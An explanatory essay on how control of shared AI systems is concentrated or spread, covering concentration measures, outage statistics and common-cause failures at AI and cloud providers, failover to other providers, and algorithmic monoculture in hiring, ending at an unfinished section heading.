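# Centralised and decentralised management of AI in large ecosystems

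## What does it mean to manage AI centrally or without a centre?

An AI ecosystem is a set of participants (organisations, operators and users) that depend on one another's AI models, data, computing power or services. When participants share a model, someone has to decide which version runs, who may use it, who gets computing power when it is scarce, and who can switch the model off. Management is central when one participant or a few make these decisions for everyone else, and decentralised when many participants divide the decisions among themselves and none can impose a decision alone.

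Suppose that forty hospitals use the same AI model to look for signs of cancer in images of tissue. A software firm built the model, a cloud provider runs it, and a drug company paid for part of the work because the model helps it find patients for clinical trials. The software firm has a new version that does better on average but worse on images from an older scanner, which six of the hospitals still own. Somebody has to decide whether all forty switch, whose images train the next version, whether the drug company may see individual results, what a small clinic pays, and whose images wait when the servers are full. If a doctor suspects that the model is missing tumours, somebody also needs the authority to stop it, even if that means acting at night or against the wishes of hospitals that can't get through the day's slides without it.

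Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Ecosystem*, describe an ecosystem of roughly this shape around Owkin, a Paris biotechnology company that works with hospitals and drug firms and makes AI tools for reading slides of breast and colorectal tumours. They argue more generally that central management lets participants pool resources, work to common standards, and handle security and risk in one place. As the ecosystem grows, though, four drawbacks emerge: single points of failure (components whose failure stops everything that depends on them), a monopoly of power, reduced flexibility, and an imbalance of resources. They therefore want mature ecosystems to move towards decentralised management.

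All of this is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues review the literature and describe one company's history, but they do not measure any of the four drawbacks or estimate how large an ecosystem has to be before they outweigh the benefits. They also concede that decentralised management has problems too. Participants come into conflict when their information arrives late or in different formats, their goals differ from those of whoever manages the system, and the code that replaces human managers can contain faults.

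Internet engineers have had a version of this argument for decades. Nottingham's *RFC 9518*, a 2023 document for people who design internet standards, defines centralisation as a state in which one entity or a small group exclusively observes, captures, controls or extracts rent from some function of the internet. Its list of harms includes imbalances of power, limits on innovation, weak competition and reduced availability, which are close to the four complaints. It also includes monoculture, where a minor flaw in one widely used product does damage everywhere at once, and self-reinforcement, where a central provider uses its access to data to improve its product in ways that rivals cannot.

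But Nottingham is more careful about cause and effect than Zhang and colleagues are. Centralisation sometimes raises availability, because a large operator has more resources for keeping a service running, and sometimes lowers it, because that operator's failures affect more people. Some functions need a centre, such as assigning internet addresses, which must be unique and so require coordination. Other functions work better with a centre, because scale lowers costs or because a complex and risky task, such as processing card payments, gets more expert attention in a few specialised organisations. The four complaints are therefore only hypotheses about any particular ecosystem.

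### Where the machines are, and who controls them

People use "decentralised" to mean either that a system runs on many machines or that control of it is spread among many parties. These two properties have little to do with each other. A system that runs on many machines is distributed, even if one party controls them all. Much of the confusion about decentralised AI comes from showing that a system is distributed and concluding that control of it is decentralised.

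The usual starting point is three network diagrams from Baran (1964), *On Distributed Communications*, a Cold War memorandum for the RAND Corporation on what sort of communications network would still work after an enemy attack. In a centralised network, every station connects to a single hub, and losing the hub cuts everybody off. In a decentralised network, several local hubs each serve their own stations and connect to one another through a higher hub. Losing one hub need not disable the whole network, but losing a few well-chosen ones will. In a distributed network there are no hubs. Each station connects to several neighbours, so messages can travel around the damage. This requires surprisingly few extra links. In simulations of a grid of 324 stations, about three times the minimum number of links kept nearly all the surviving stations in contact after a heavy attack.

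These diagrams show only how stations are connected. A single army or telephone company could own every station in the mesh and give orders to all of them, and the diagram would look the same. Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman (2021), in *Decentralisation*, argue that many people have nonetheless taken the diagrams to show who holds power, and that a network's shape rarely captures how power flows through it.

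In 2017, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed assessing centralisation on three separate axes. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (Axelsen, Jensen and Ross, 2022) summarises the axes as follows. The architectural axis concerns how many computers make up the system. The political axis concerns how many people or organisations control those computers. The logical axis concerns how the interface and data structures fit together, or roughly whether the system appears as one thing or as many.

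If the cloud provider runs the hospitals' model on 3,000 servers in three continents, the system is architecturally highly decentralised, and a fire in one data centre would barely slow it down. But it is politically centralised if the software firm holds the only key for updates, because the firm can then change or withdraw the model on all 3,000 servers at any time, and no hospital can prevent it. It is also logically centralised, since every hospital gets answers from the same version. Large cloud services are like this in practice. Nottingham points out that their operators build in a great deal of redundancy but generally rely on a single body of code, a small selection of hardware and one control system, and a fault in any of these can bring down the whole service.

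The reverse arrangement is also possible. The forty hospitals could keep their model on a single server and agree that any change needs twenty-one votes. That would be reckless engineering, but the management would be decentralised. The Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses, is a real example of a mixture. Many local servers look up names, but there is only one authoritative set of names, because otherwise the same name would lead different people to different places. A body called ICANN manages this set, with many groups of stakeholders taking part in its governance. Many people think this arrangement is good enough, but others regard ICANN's oversight as illegitimate, so people can disagree about how much decentralisation is sufficient even when the system is well understood.

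*Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) turns the distinction into a formal definition. It criticises the literature for calling systems decentralised without saying in what respect, so that two papers can give the same design opposite labels and both be right. Under its definition, anyone who uses the word must name a subject (the thing in question, such as the data or the training) and an anchor (the sense in which something counts as a centre, such as ownership or authority). There are then three counts: how many copies or parts of the subject exist, how many network nodes hold them, and how many separate centres those nodes belong to under the chosen anchor. If the 3,000 servers each hold one copy of the diagnostic model, and the anchor is authority over updates, the counts are 3,000, 3,000 and 1. Only the third count bears on whether the model is decentralised, and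 a count of 1 means that it is not.

*The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, a reply to Buterin from a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests heavily in blockchain projects, goes further. It proposes using "decentralised" only for the structure of power, since engineers already have "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the other uses. This seems right for questions of management. Architecture is a separate question, though it still matters a great deal to anyone worried about outages.

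Even the political axis can be hard to judge, because formal control may differ from effective control. Bodó and colleagues observe that once a group passes a certain size, power tends to gather with the members who have the time, reputation and resources to take part in governing it. All forty hospitals may have a vote on the new version, but if only two large teaching hospitals employ anyone who can evaluate a diagnostic model, the other thirty-eight will probably vote as those two advise.

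### The layers at which control can differ

An AI service also has several layers, so control over it can be divided. For example, when a hospital uses AI to analyse a tissue image, the hospital decides whether that data may leave the building. A doctor opens the image in an application, whose maker has chosen the model that analyses it. The model's developer decides what the model reports and when a new version replaces the old one. The model runs in a cloud, whose provider sets the price of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) and decides whose jobs run first. The cloud runs on chips, and a manufacturer with more orders than it can fill has some influence over which cloud providers get them. Laws, contracts and technical standards, each written by different parties, apply to all these layers.

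Each of the six layers can have a different pattern of control, so whether an ecosystem is decentralised usually depends on which layer is meant. For example, Zhang and colleagues present Owkin's research network as decentralised. This is true of its data, because the partners train models together by federated learning, in which each keeps its own records and shares only updates to the model. But Owkin designs the diagnostic tools itself. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues distinguish decentralised data from decentralised computation and decentralised coordination. They have the same reservation about federated learning in general, which in its usual form spreads out the data but leaves a central coordinator in charge of the process.

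The layers also interact, and Nottingham warns that efforts to decentralise a function often just move the centre somewhere else. Email's open standard, for example, still lets anyone in principle run a mail server and exchange messages with everyone else's, but control has built up in a part of the system that the standard does not govern. As unwanted commercial mail spread, the defences against it became complicated, and running a server became so much work that many organisations handed the job to large providers. Those providers now filter mail for so many people that if one of them decides a small server's messages are junk, the small server's owner has little recourse.

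The hospitals could easily repeat this. Suppose they switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, to stop depending on the software firm. The firm can no longer alter their model or take it away. But if all forty rent servers from the same cloud provider, they now depend on that provider, which can raise its prices or close their accounts. They may still be better off, since moving a downloaded model to a new cloud is likely to be easier than replacing a model they never possessed. To judge how far centralisation threatens availability, Nottingham suggests asking what stops users from switching to another provider or using two at once.

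### Measuring how concentrated control is

Central management means that "one or a few" participants decide, but "a few" is vague. Researchers have several ways to make it more precise, all of which begin with a list of shares. Suppose that six companies supply all the compute in an ecosystem, with shares of 30, 25, 15, 10, 10 and 10 percent.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares:

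HHI = 30² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 2,050

The score is 10,000 when one owner holds everything and close to zero when ownership is split among a very large number of tiny owners. Some papers write the shares as fractions, in which case the top score is 1 and the example scores 0.205. Squaring gives large shares disproportionate weight. The company with 30 percent adds 900 to the total, while the three companies with 10 percent each add 300 between them.

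The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of income inequality, and Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) traces it to the Italian statistician Corrado Gini. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, towards 1. It equals the sum of the differences between each participant's share and every other participant's share, divided by 2n²m, where n is the number of participants and m is their average share. The six companies form fifteen pairs, whose differences add up to 150. The formula counts each pair in both directions, which makes 300. With n = 6 and m = 16.67, the divisor is 1,200, so the coefficient is 300 / 1,200 = 0.25.

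The Nakamoto coefficient, which comes from research on blockchains, is the smallest number of participants who together hold a controlling share, normally more than half. Here the largest company has 30 percent and the two largest together have 55 percent, so the coefficient is 2. Unlike with the other two measures, a *low* score means that control is concentrated.

The three measures can disagree badly, as a few more cases show:

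| Shares (percent) | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Gini coefficient | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner with 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Two owners with 50 each | 5,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 30, 25, 15, 10, 10, 10 | 2,050 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 30, 25, and 45 owners with 1 each | 1,570 | 0.51 | 2 |
| A thousand owners with 0.1 each | 10 | 0 | 501 |

The zeros in the Gini column are the most serious problem. The Gini coefficient is zero for two equal owners, for a thousand equal owners, and for a monopolist, because there is no other owner to compare with. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with one, two and four owners, and concludes that the coefficient measures inequality and shouldn't be used to measure decentralisation, although researchers often use it that way.

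The fourth row, a subtler case, keeps the two largest companies as they were and replaces the other four with forty-five small ones. Advocates of either side could cite an accurate figure from this row. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index falls, which indicates lower concentration, but the Gini coefficient doubles because there are now many small companies to compare with the two giants. The Nakamoto coefficient stays the same because it counts only the companies in the smallest controlling group.

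It also matters who gets onto the list. Add 94 hospitals that own no compute at all to the original six companies, and the Gini coefficient jumps from 0.25 to 0.955, while the other two measures stay exactly where they were. For the complaint about unequal resources this is an advantage, since the people with nothing are the whole point. For the complaint about monopoly the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the better guide, and it comes with a handy guarantee, which *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) derives: at a score of 2,500 or less, no single participant can hold a majority. (A score above 2,500 but no higher than 5,000 leaves the question open: two equal owners score exactly 5,000, and neither has a majority. Above 5,000, somebody must have one.)

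The Nakamoto coefficient comes nearest to the definition of central management, because it counts how many participants would have to agree before they could overrule the rest. But Ju and colleagues point out that it presupposes a threshold beyond which a coalition controls the system. There is such a threshold if the hospitals decide by majority vote, but usually not in a market for compute. Two companies with 55 percent of the servers can't dictate terms to the customers of the other four.

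All these numbers also rest on the assumption that the names on the list are independent of one another. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that their data might count several accounts under one controller as several participants. Independence can also fail for technical reasons. In March 2022 thieves took more than $625 million from Ronin, a blockchain used mainly for games, after using a single vulnerability to break into five of the computers that approve its transactions.

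Szeląg and colleagues think better data would not fully fix the weakness, because a list of shares leaves out the relationships between participants. The six compute companies might all run the same control software or lease space in the same data centre. One fault could then stop all six, but their Herfindahl-Hirschman index would still be 2,050.

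## When does a shared AI provider become a single point of failure?

A shared AI provider becomes a single point of failure when everything runs through it and nothing else can do the job in time. Suppose forty hospitals use one provider to read slides. They can keep working through many kinds of fault, such as a broken server, because another server can take its requests. But if the login system breaks, all forty hospitals have to stop, however many servers the provider has, because every request must pass the login first. Backups are the usual solution, and their value depends mostly on whether they fail for the same reasons as the system they back up.

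### Availability in series and in parallel

Availability is the share of time for which a component works. Components are in series when a service needs all of them, and the availability of the whole is then the product of the separate availabilities. Suppose that a hospital needs its own network (99.9 percent), the application in which doctors open images (99.9 percent) and the diagnostic model (99.5 percent):

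0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 = 0.993

Over 90 days this comes to about 15 hours of downtime, and the model accounts for nearly 11 of them.

Components are in parallel when any one of them is enough. The service then fails only when all of them fail at once, so the thing to multiply is the share of time for which each one is down. With two diagnostic models that each work 99.5 percent of the time:

1 − (0.005 × 0.005) = 0.999975

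Each model still fails for 11 hours a quarter, but one extra subscription cuts the hospital's time without any model to about three minutes. This figure assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that an outage of one model does not make an outage of the other more likely.

Common-cause failures, in which several supposedly separate components fail for one shared reason, break this assumption. Reliability engineers have a simple way of allowing for them, the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures hit all the copies together. If each of two components is down for a share q of the time, both are down for a share of roughly

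βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each of the hospital's two models is unavailable 0.5% of the time (q = 0.005) and 5% of failures hit both (β = 0.05), the hospital has no model for 35 minutes a quarter, compared with three if all failures were independent. Buying a third model would hardly help, since about 32 of the 35 minutes come from shared failures that would hit it too. The hospital would do better to find out what the first two models have in common.

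OpenAI had a failure of this kind on 21 November 2026. Its authentication service relied on two copies of a database, and one maintenance job knocked out both, according to *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on the company's own write-up. Keeping a second copy is good protection against a broken machine, but it did not protect the service from OpenAI's own maintenance. The incident lasted 211 minutes, and at its peak 75 percent of requests to ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed.

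### The outages of 3 September 2026

Rival companies ought to be more independent of each other than two databases in one company, and their published figures allow a rough check. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the availability that the providers reported for the 90 days up to early September 2026: 99.64 percent for ChatGPT and 99.4 percent for claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot. Ninety days contain 129,600 minutes, so the figures correspond to about 467 and 778 minutes of downtime. If the failures were independent, both services would be down together for

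0.0036 × 0.006 × 129,600 ≈ 3 minutes

in the whole quarter. On the morning of 3 September, OpenAI logged an incident from 14:58 to 16:55 UTC and Anthropic logged one from 13:26 to 16:16. These overlap for 78 minutes. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, failed during the same morning.

The comparison of 78 minutes with three is much weaker evidence than it looks that the two companies share a hidden weakness. One reason is that the length of the overlap depends on how OpenAI's outage is timed. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the routing error behind OpenAI's trouble lasted from 14:43 to 15:17, which would cut the overlap to 34 minutes. Counting from 14:43 until OpenAI closed the incident gives 93 minutes. Both outages were also partial, because many requests still got through while the companies logged elevated error rates.

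The three-minute estimate is even less reliable. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators such as OpenAI count a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 of a minute when they report availability. If both companies' figures still include this discount, and all their downtime was partial, then the 467 and 778 minutes represent about 1,560 and 2,590 minutes of partial outage. If those outages were independent, the expected overlap would be 31 minutes. The paper also reports that incidents peak between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have more of them on weekdays. If all the outages fell within a 40-hour working week, the expected overlap would rise to more than two hours. Both assumptions are extreme, but together they could explain the entire observed overlap without any shared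 component.

No provider has named a shared cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue", and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Some coverage pointed to a data-centre region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but Notebookcheck found no incident there in Microsoft's public history. The most suggestive evidence links Claude and Grok, whose troubles began within about seven minutes of each other, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. SpaceX later apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and WIRED pointed out that Anthropic had announced a compute partnership with the company. Shared reliance on SpaceX's computing may explain both outages, but nobody has confirmed this, and it wouldn't explain OpenAI's.

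A single day can't establish how often outages coincide, particularly a day that attracted attention because they did. Chu and colleagues used a longer record, gathering every outage that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had reported up to August 2024. They concluded that outages at different providers were uncorrelated, so customers could use one provider as a backup for another. Their own counts look slightly less reassuring. ChatGPT had an outage on 11 percent of all days, but on 24 percent of the days when Claude had one. The second figure is based on only seven shared days, compared with about three expected by chance, and the weekday pattern may explain some of the difference. A second provider still looks like a good backup, but not as good as multiplying the two outage rates would suggest.

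### How a fault at Amazon spread

The clouds that AI services run on are a more obvious source of common-cause failures. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one region of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, disrupted a large part of the internet. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to a single empty address record.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use internally. They look up its address in the Domain Name System. One program regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should answer at that address. Three copies of a second program, each at a separate site, apply the latest plan. AWS had three copies so that updates would continue if one site failed.

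Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it acted, a second copy had applied a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the second copy then deleted that plan for being old. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand. The redundancy contributed to the failure, because a single copy would have had no other copy to conflict with.

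The engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption went on for nearly twelve more. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers could not renew its leases on them, the short-term records it needs before it can start anything new on a server. When the database came back, there were so many leases to renew at once that they expired before the system could finish, which added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this and eventually recovered by slowing the incoming work and restarting machines. New servers then started without working network connections, because a backlog had built up in the system that configures them. These servers alternately passed and failed automatic health checks, which took capacity out of service, including capacity that was working, so engineers had to switch off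 the automatic failover.

Converge Digest reported problems in more than 75 AWS services, including SageMaker, which companies use to build and run machine-learning models. Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. An AI company whose model was loaded on such a server, and which did not need DynamoDB for logins or chat histories, could in principle have kept answering, but it couldn't have added servers in the region as the working day began. Using another region did not fully protect customers either, because Amazon's data-warehouse service looked up user groups in Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some of its customers could not log in with their usual credentials in any region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a smaller failure of the same database in September 2015, which also affected services that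 depended on it.

DynamoDB is a hub, and networks with hubs are vulnerable to losing them. Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed this in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They simulated networks in which most nodes have a few links and a handful have many, then removed some nodes and measured the average shortest path between the rest. Removing 5 percent of the nodes at random made almost no difference, because nearly all of these were minor ones. Removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled the average path. On a map of the real internet, removing 2.5 percent of nodes at random had no effect, while removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled the average path.

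A network with hubs can therefore look sturdy for years, since random faults rarely hit a hub. The simulation probably understates the risk to cloud computing, because its nodes fail only when they are removed, whereas AWS's services failed one after another because each depended on the last. Albert and colleagues thought of the removal of hubs as an attack, but a software bug can evidently have the same effect. So can an owner who decides to cut customers off, although that is a question about power more than engineering.

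### What the incident records show

Incidents at AI providers mostly fit this picture of frequent small faults and rare large ones. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. About 96 percent affected a single endpoint, an address to which customers send requests. About 60 percent began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and computes its answers, typically because requests took too long or machines ran out of memory or other resources. Another 20 percent began in the infrastructure, for example with faulty machines.

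*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period at the same company, from 2020 to early 2024. Generative AI incidents took about 70 percent longer to fix than those in Microsoft's other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, discovered 38 percent of them, against 14 percent elsewhere, partly because a model can return nonsense while every technical indicator looks normal. Infrastructure, configuration and code bugs caused roughly equal shares of the serious incidents, while customers' mistakes and operators' errors caused smaller shares. Nearly half the services were still in development or preview, so mature services may do better.

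How far a fault spreads depends on the provider's design. In the records that Chu and colleagues collected, 72 percent of Anthropic's incidents hit all three of the services they tracked: the chatbot, the programming interface and the developers' console. At OpenAI only 8 percent hit all four of its tracked services, and more than half hit just one. A hospital that kept Claude's website as a backup for an application built on Claude would therefore have gained very little. (Both companies have rebuilt much of their infrastructure since 2024, so the percentages are probably out of date.)

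These studies rely on what providers record about themselves, and only 6 percent of the incident reports in the public data explained what had gone wrong. User complaints are an independent source. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, of 3.72 million problem reports that Americans filed on the website Downdetector from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. The combined total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot rose from 6 disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

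This doesn't mean that AI services became eight times less reliable, because growth in users can also add disruption days. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025, when it had far fewer users, and those quiet months pull down the median for the whole period. If a service with a median of 100 reports a day grows to twenty times as many users, and they complain at the same rate, an ordinary day brings 2,000 reports and counts as a disruption. ChatGPT's median was high from the start, so it had only two disruption days in the quarter, even though it produced four of the five largest spikes in the AI data, including about 68,000 reports on one day in December 2025.

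User reports also can't locate a fault. As the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* explains, a failed prompt or an endless login loop can originate in the AI product, the provider's routing and scheduling systems, the cloud, or the network services at the edge. Some users blame the wrong company. Downdetector received around 500 complaints about Gemini on 3 September, but Google's public records show no incident that day. Ookla's data show that far more people now notice when these services fail, as one would expect when more work depends on them.

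### Running one's own model

To avoid provider outages, a hospital could download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware. A provider's login system or maintenance job could then no longer stop the model, but someone would still have to keep it running and fix its failures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 705 failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models reported on the software-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 61 percent were crashes. In another third, the model ran but didn't work properly, usually because it produced gibberish, repeated itself or stopped early.

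Few of the failures came from the models themselves. Nearly half came from the environment around the model: incompatible versions of software libraries, too little memory, or trouble splitting a model across several processors. Another quarter were mistakes in configuration or use. A commercial provider's engineers would otherwise handle these problems. The study counts complaints, and nobody knows how many installations ran without trouble, so it can't show whether self-hosted models fail more often than commercial ones. It does show that when users run their own models, failures occur in their systems instead of the provider's.

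Separate installations can be worthwhile even if each is less reliable than a shared model, because they are less likely to fail together. Suppose forty hospitals share a model that works 99.5 percent of the time, while a hospital running its own, with one engineer and no spare machine, would manage only 99 percent. With the shared model, all forty hospitals lose the same 11 hours or so a quarter. With separate installations, each loses about 22 hours, but at different times. All forty would be working about two-thirds of the time, and there would almost never be more than three down at once, so a hospital in trouble could send its urgent slides to a neighbour. The shared model is better for routine work that can wait until the afternoon, but separate installations may well be safer for a service that a region can't do without.

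The advantage shrinks if the forty installations are copies of one another. Yu and colleagues found much the same root causes in three model families from three different companies, because users run them on the same underlying software. If every hospital installs the same faulty library update on the same night, the result is again a common-cause failure, and each hospital's engineers have to fix it separately.

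### Switching to another provider

Most organisations will prefer to keep using commercial models and switch to another when one fails, which engineers call failover. A program called a gateway passes requests from the hospital's application to the first provider. If too many requests produce errors or slow answers, the gateway redirects requests to the second provider.

Every request passes through the gateway, so when it fails the hospital loses access to both models. If the gateway works 99.9 percent of the time, the hospital will be cut off for more than two hours a quarter, even though the two models would almost never be down together. Gateways can also fail without triggering an alarm. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes one that handled two requests from the same conversation at once and saved one over the other. Part of the conversation was lost, the model answered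 without it, and the system reported success every time. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, whose business is in this area, and they list only five types of failure, so their catalogue is little evidence of how common such faults are.

Retries can make a provider's brief error worse. In one test, 100 automated agents received such an error, waited for the same fixed interval and then tried again together. Each round of retries used up the provider's request limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The standard remedy is to make each agent wait for a random time, so that the retries spread out.

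Random delays don't help when the second provider lacks the capacity. Suppose two providers handle 80 and 20 percent of an ecosystem's requests, and each can carry a quarter more than its normal load. If the small one fails, the large one can absorb the extra traffic. If the large one fails, the small one faces five times its usual load and has capacity for only a quarter of all requests. If it tries to serve everybody, it may slow down until it fails too, and its original customers also lose their service. A hospital can test its failover plan and miss this problem, because other customers aren't switching to the same provider during the test.

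Spare capacity for AI is expensive because the processors are scarce. Even within Microsoft, rerouting traffic was the first effective remedy in only 7 of the 156 incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, although it shortened disruptions when it worked. They say the supply of spare processors limits how quickly the platform can move work off broken machines. Chen and colleagues found that failover resolved just 2.7 percent of serious incidents in the earlier period. Both figures are for moves within one company, where the models and software stay the same.

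Moving between companies is harder. The hospital has to test the second model beforehand on its own slides and scanners, and again whenever either provider releases a new version. The two models may also miss the same tumours, which uptime figures would not show. The hospital needs a contract that reserves capacity during a surge, since an ordinary subscription only gives it a place in the queue. It also needs to find out whose cloud the second provider rents, which Notebookcheck notes is nearly impossible to tell from outside. A hospital that can't arrange all this might do better to run a smaller model on its own machines for urgent cases and have a pathologist examine the rest under a microscope.

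## Do rival AI models make the same mistakes?

A service that never goes offline can still be a single point of failure, because everyone who relies on its judgement repeats its errors. If forty hospitals use one diagnostic model and it can't recognise a rare tumour, all forty will miss that tumour, and a patient who seeks a second opinion at another of them will get the same wrong answer. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Most of their work is about hiring, where many employers screen applicants with software from the same few vendors.

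Suppose that 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and that each employer's screening model wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten employers reject the same qualified person is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. About 65 percent of the applicants (1 − 0.9¹⁰) suffer at least one wrongful rejection, but practically everyone gets through somewhere. If all ten employers use the same model, it wrongly rejects 100 people, and each of them fails at all ten. The other 900 have no trouble at all. Both cases produce 1,000 wrongful rejections out of 10,000 applications, so no employer could tell them apart from its own records.

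### Why a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers who share a hiring model may not hire better people, even if the model is more accurate than what each employer used before.

In the basic model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that neither firm can see. A firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates, or it can use a ranking from an algorithm. Both methods make random mistakes, but the algorithm makes fewer. The two firms' recruiters make mistakes independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates always accept.

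For example, take three candidates who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. (These figures come from the Mallows model, a standard formula in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, here by a factor of 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm.) The average value of a firm's hire is then:

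| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A firm gets a better hire with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. They then get 6.19, when they would have got 6.21 by keeping their recruiters. The loss comes from the firm that hires second, which has to take the algorithm's second choice because both firms use the same ranking. If the firms used their own recruiters, they would often disagree about who is best, and the second firm could then hire its own first choice.

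Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap occurs at some level of algorithmic accuracy whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either is better on average than the second choice. The second is that the firm hiring second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to be left. Under the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiters if the algorithm is only as accurate as they are. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, the second condition implies that both firms would gain if neither used the algorithm. This is still true when the algorithm is slightly better, but both firms will then choose it. The result resembles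 Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

The trap is fairly narrow. In the example, it exists only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59 and 60.5 percent of the time. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, both firms gain from sharing it. The losses can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4 percent and another, with three firms, in which average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551, although they also construct cases where hiring goes from profitable to loss-making. Their conditions don't always hold. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard ranking formula, sharing an algorithm never does any harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seriously threaten overall welfare there.

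### Whether the same people fail everywhere

The harm to individuals could be much larger, and it depends on how far real decisions are from independent. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure of what they call outcome homogenisation:

H = (share of people who fail with every decision-maker) / (product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates)

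An H of 1 means that people fail everywhere as often as they would if decisions were independent, and higher values mean that failures are concentrated on the same people. For two employers who share a model with a 10 percent error rate, H is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. For ten such employers it is a billion, so H can only be used to compare groups of the same size.

The paper also tests whether models built from shared components have more homogeneous failures. Sharing training data reliably made failures more homogeneous on three datasets. Building on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, did so only sometimes. The effect depended a lot on how the model was adapted. Training a small extra layer on top of the model gave more homogeneous results than retraining the model itself.

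*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and pymetrics trains models to compare their play with that of people already in the job. It reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against them at several companies.

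The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If their decisions were independent, 3 percent of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected from all four, and about one in 6,000 of those who applied for ten would be rejected from all ten. The observed rates were 10 percent and 4 percent. The independence estimates are somewhat too low because some jobs have higher rejection rates than others, but the observed rates also exceeded a baseline that accounted for this.

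These rejections weren't necessarily mistakes, since a weak applicant should expect to fail in many places. The researchers compared them with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 invented applications went to 108 large American companies, and repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. But those applications were designed to be about equally attractive, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess at pymetrics is due to the shared vendor.

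The vendor did not shut anyone out completely either. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. But in a simulation where people applied for a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### How often models from different companies agree on a wrong answer

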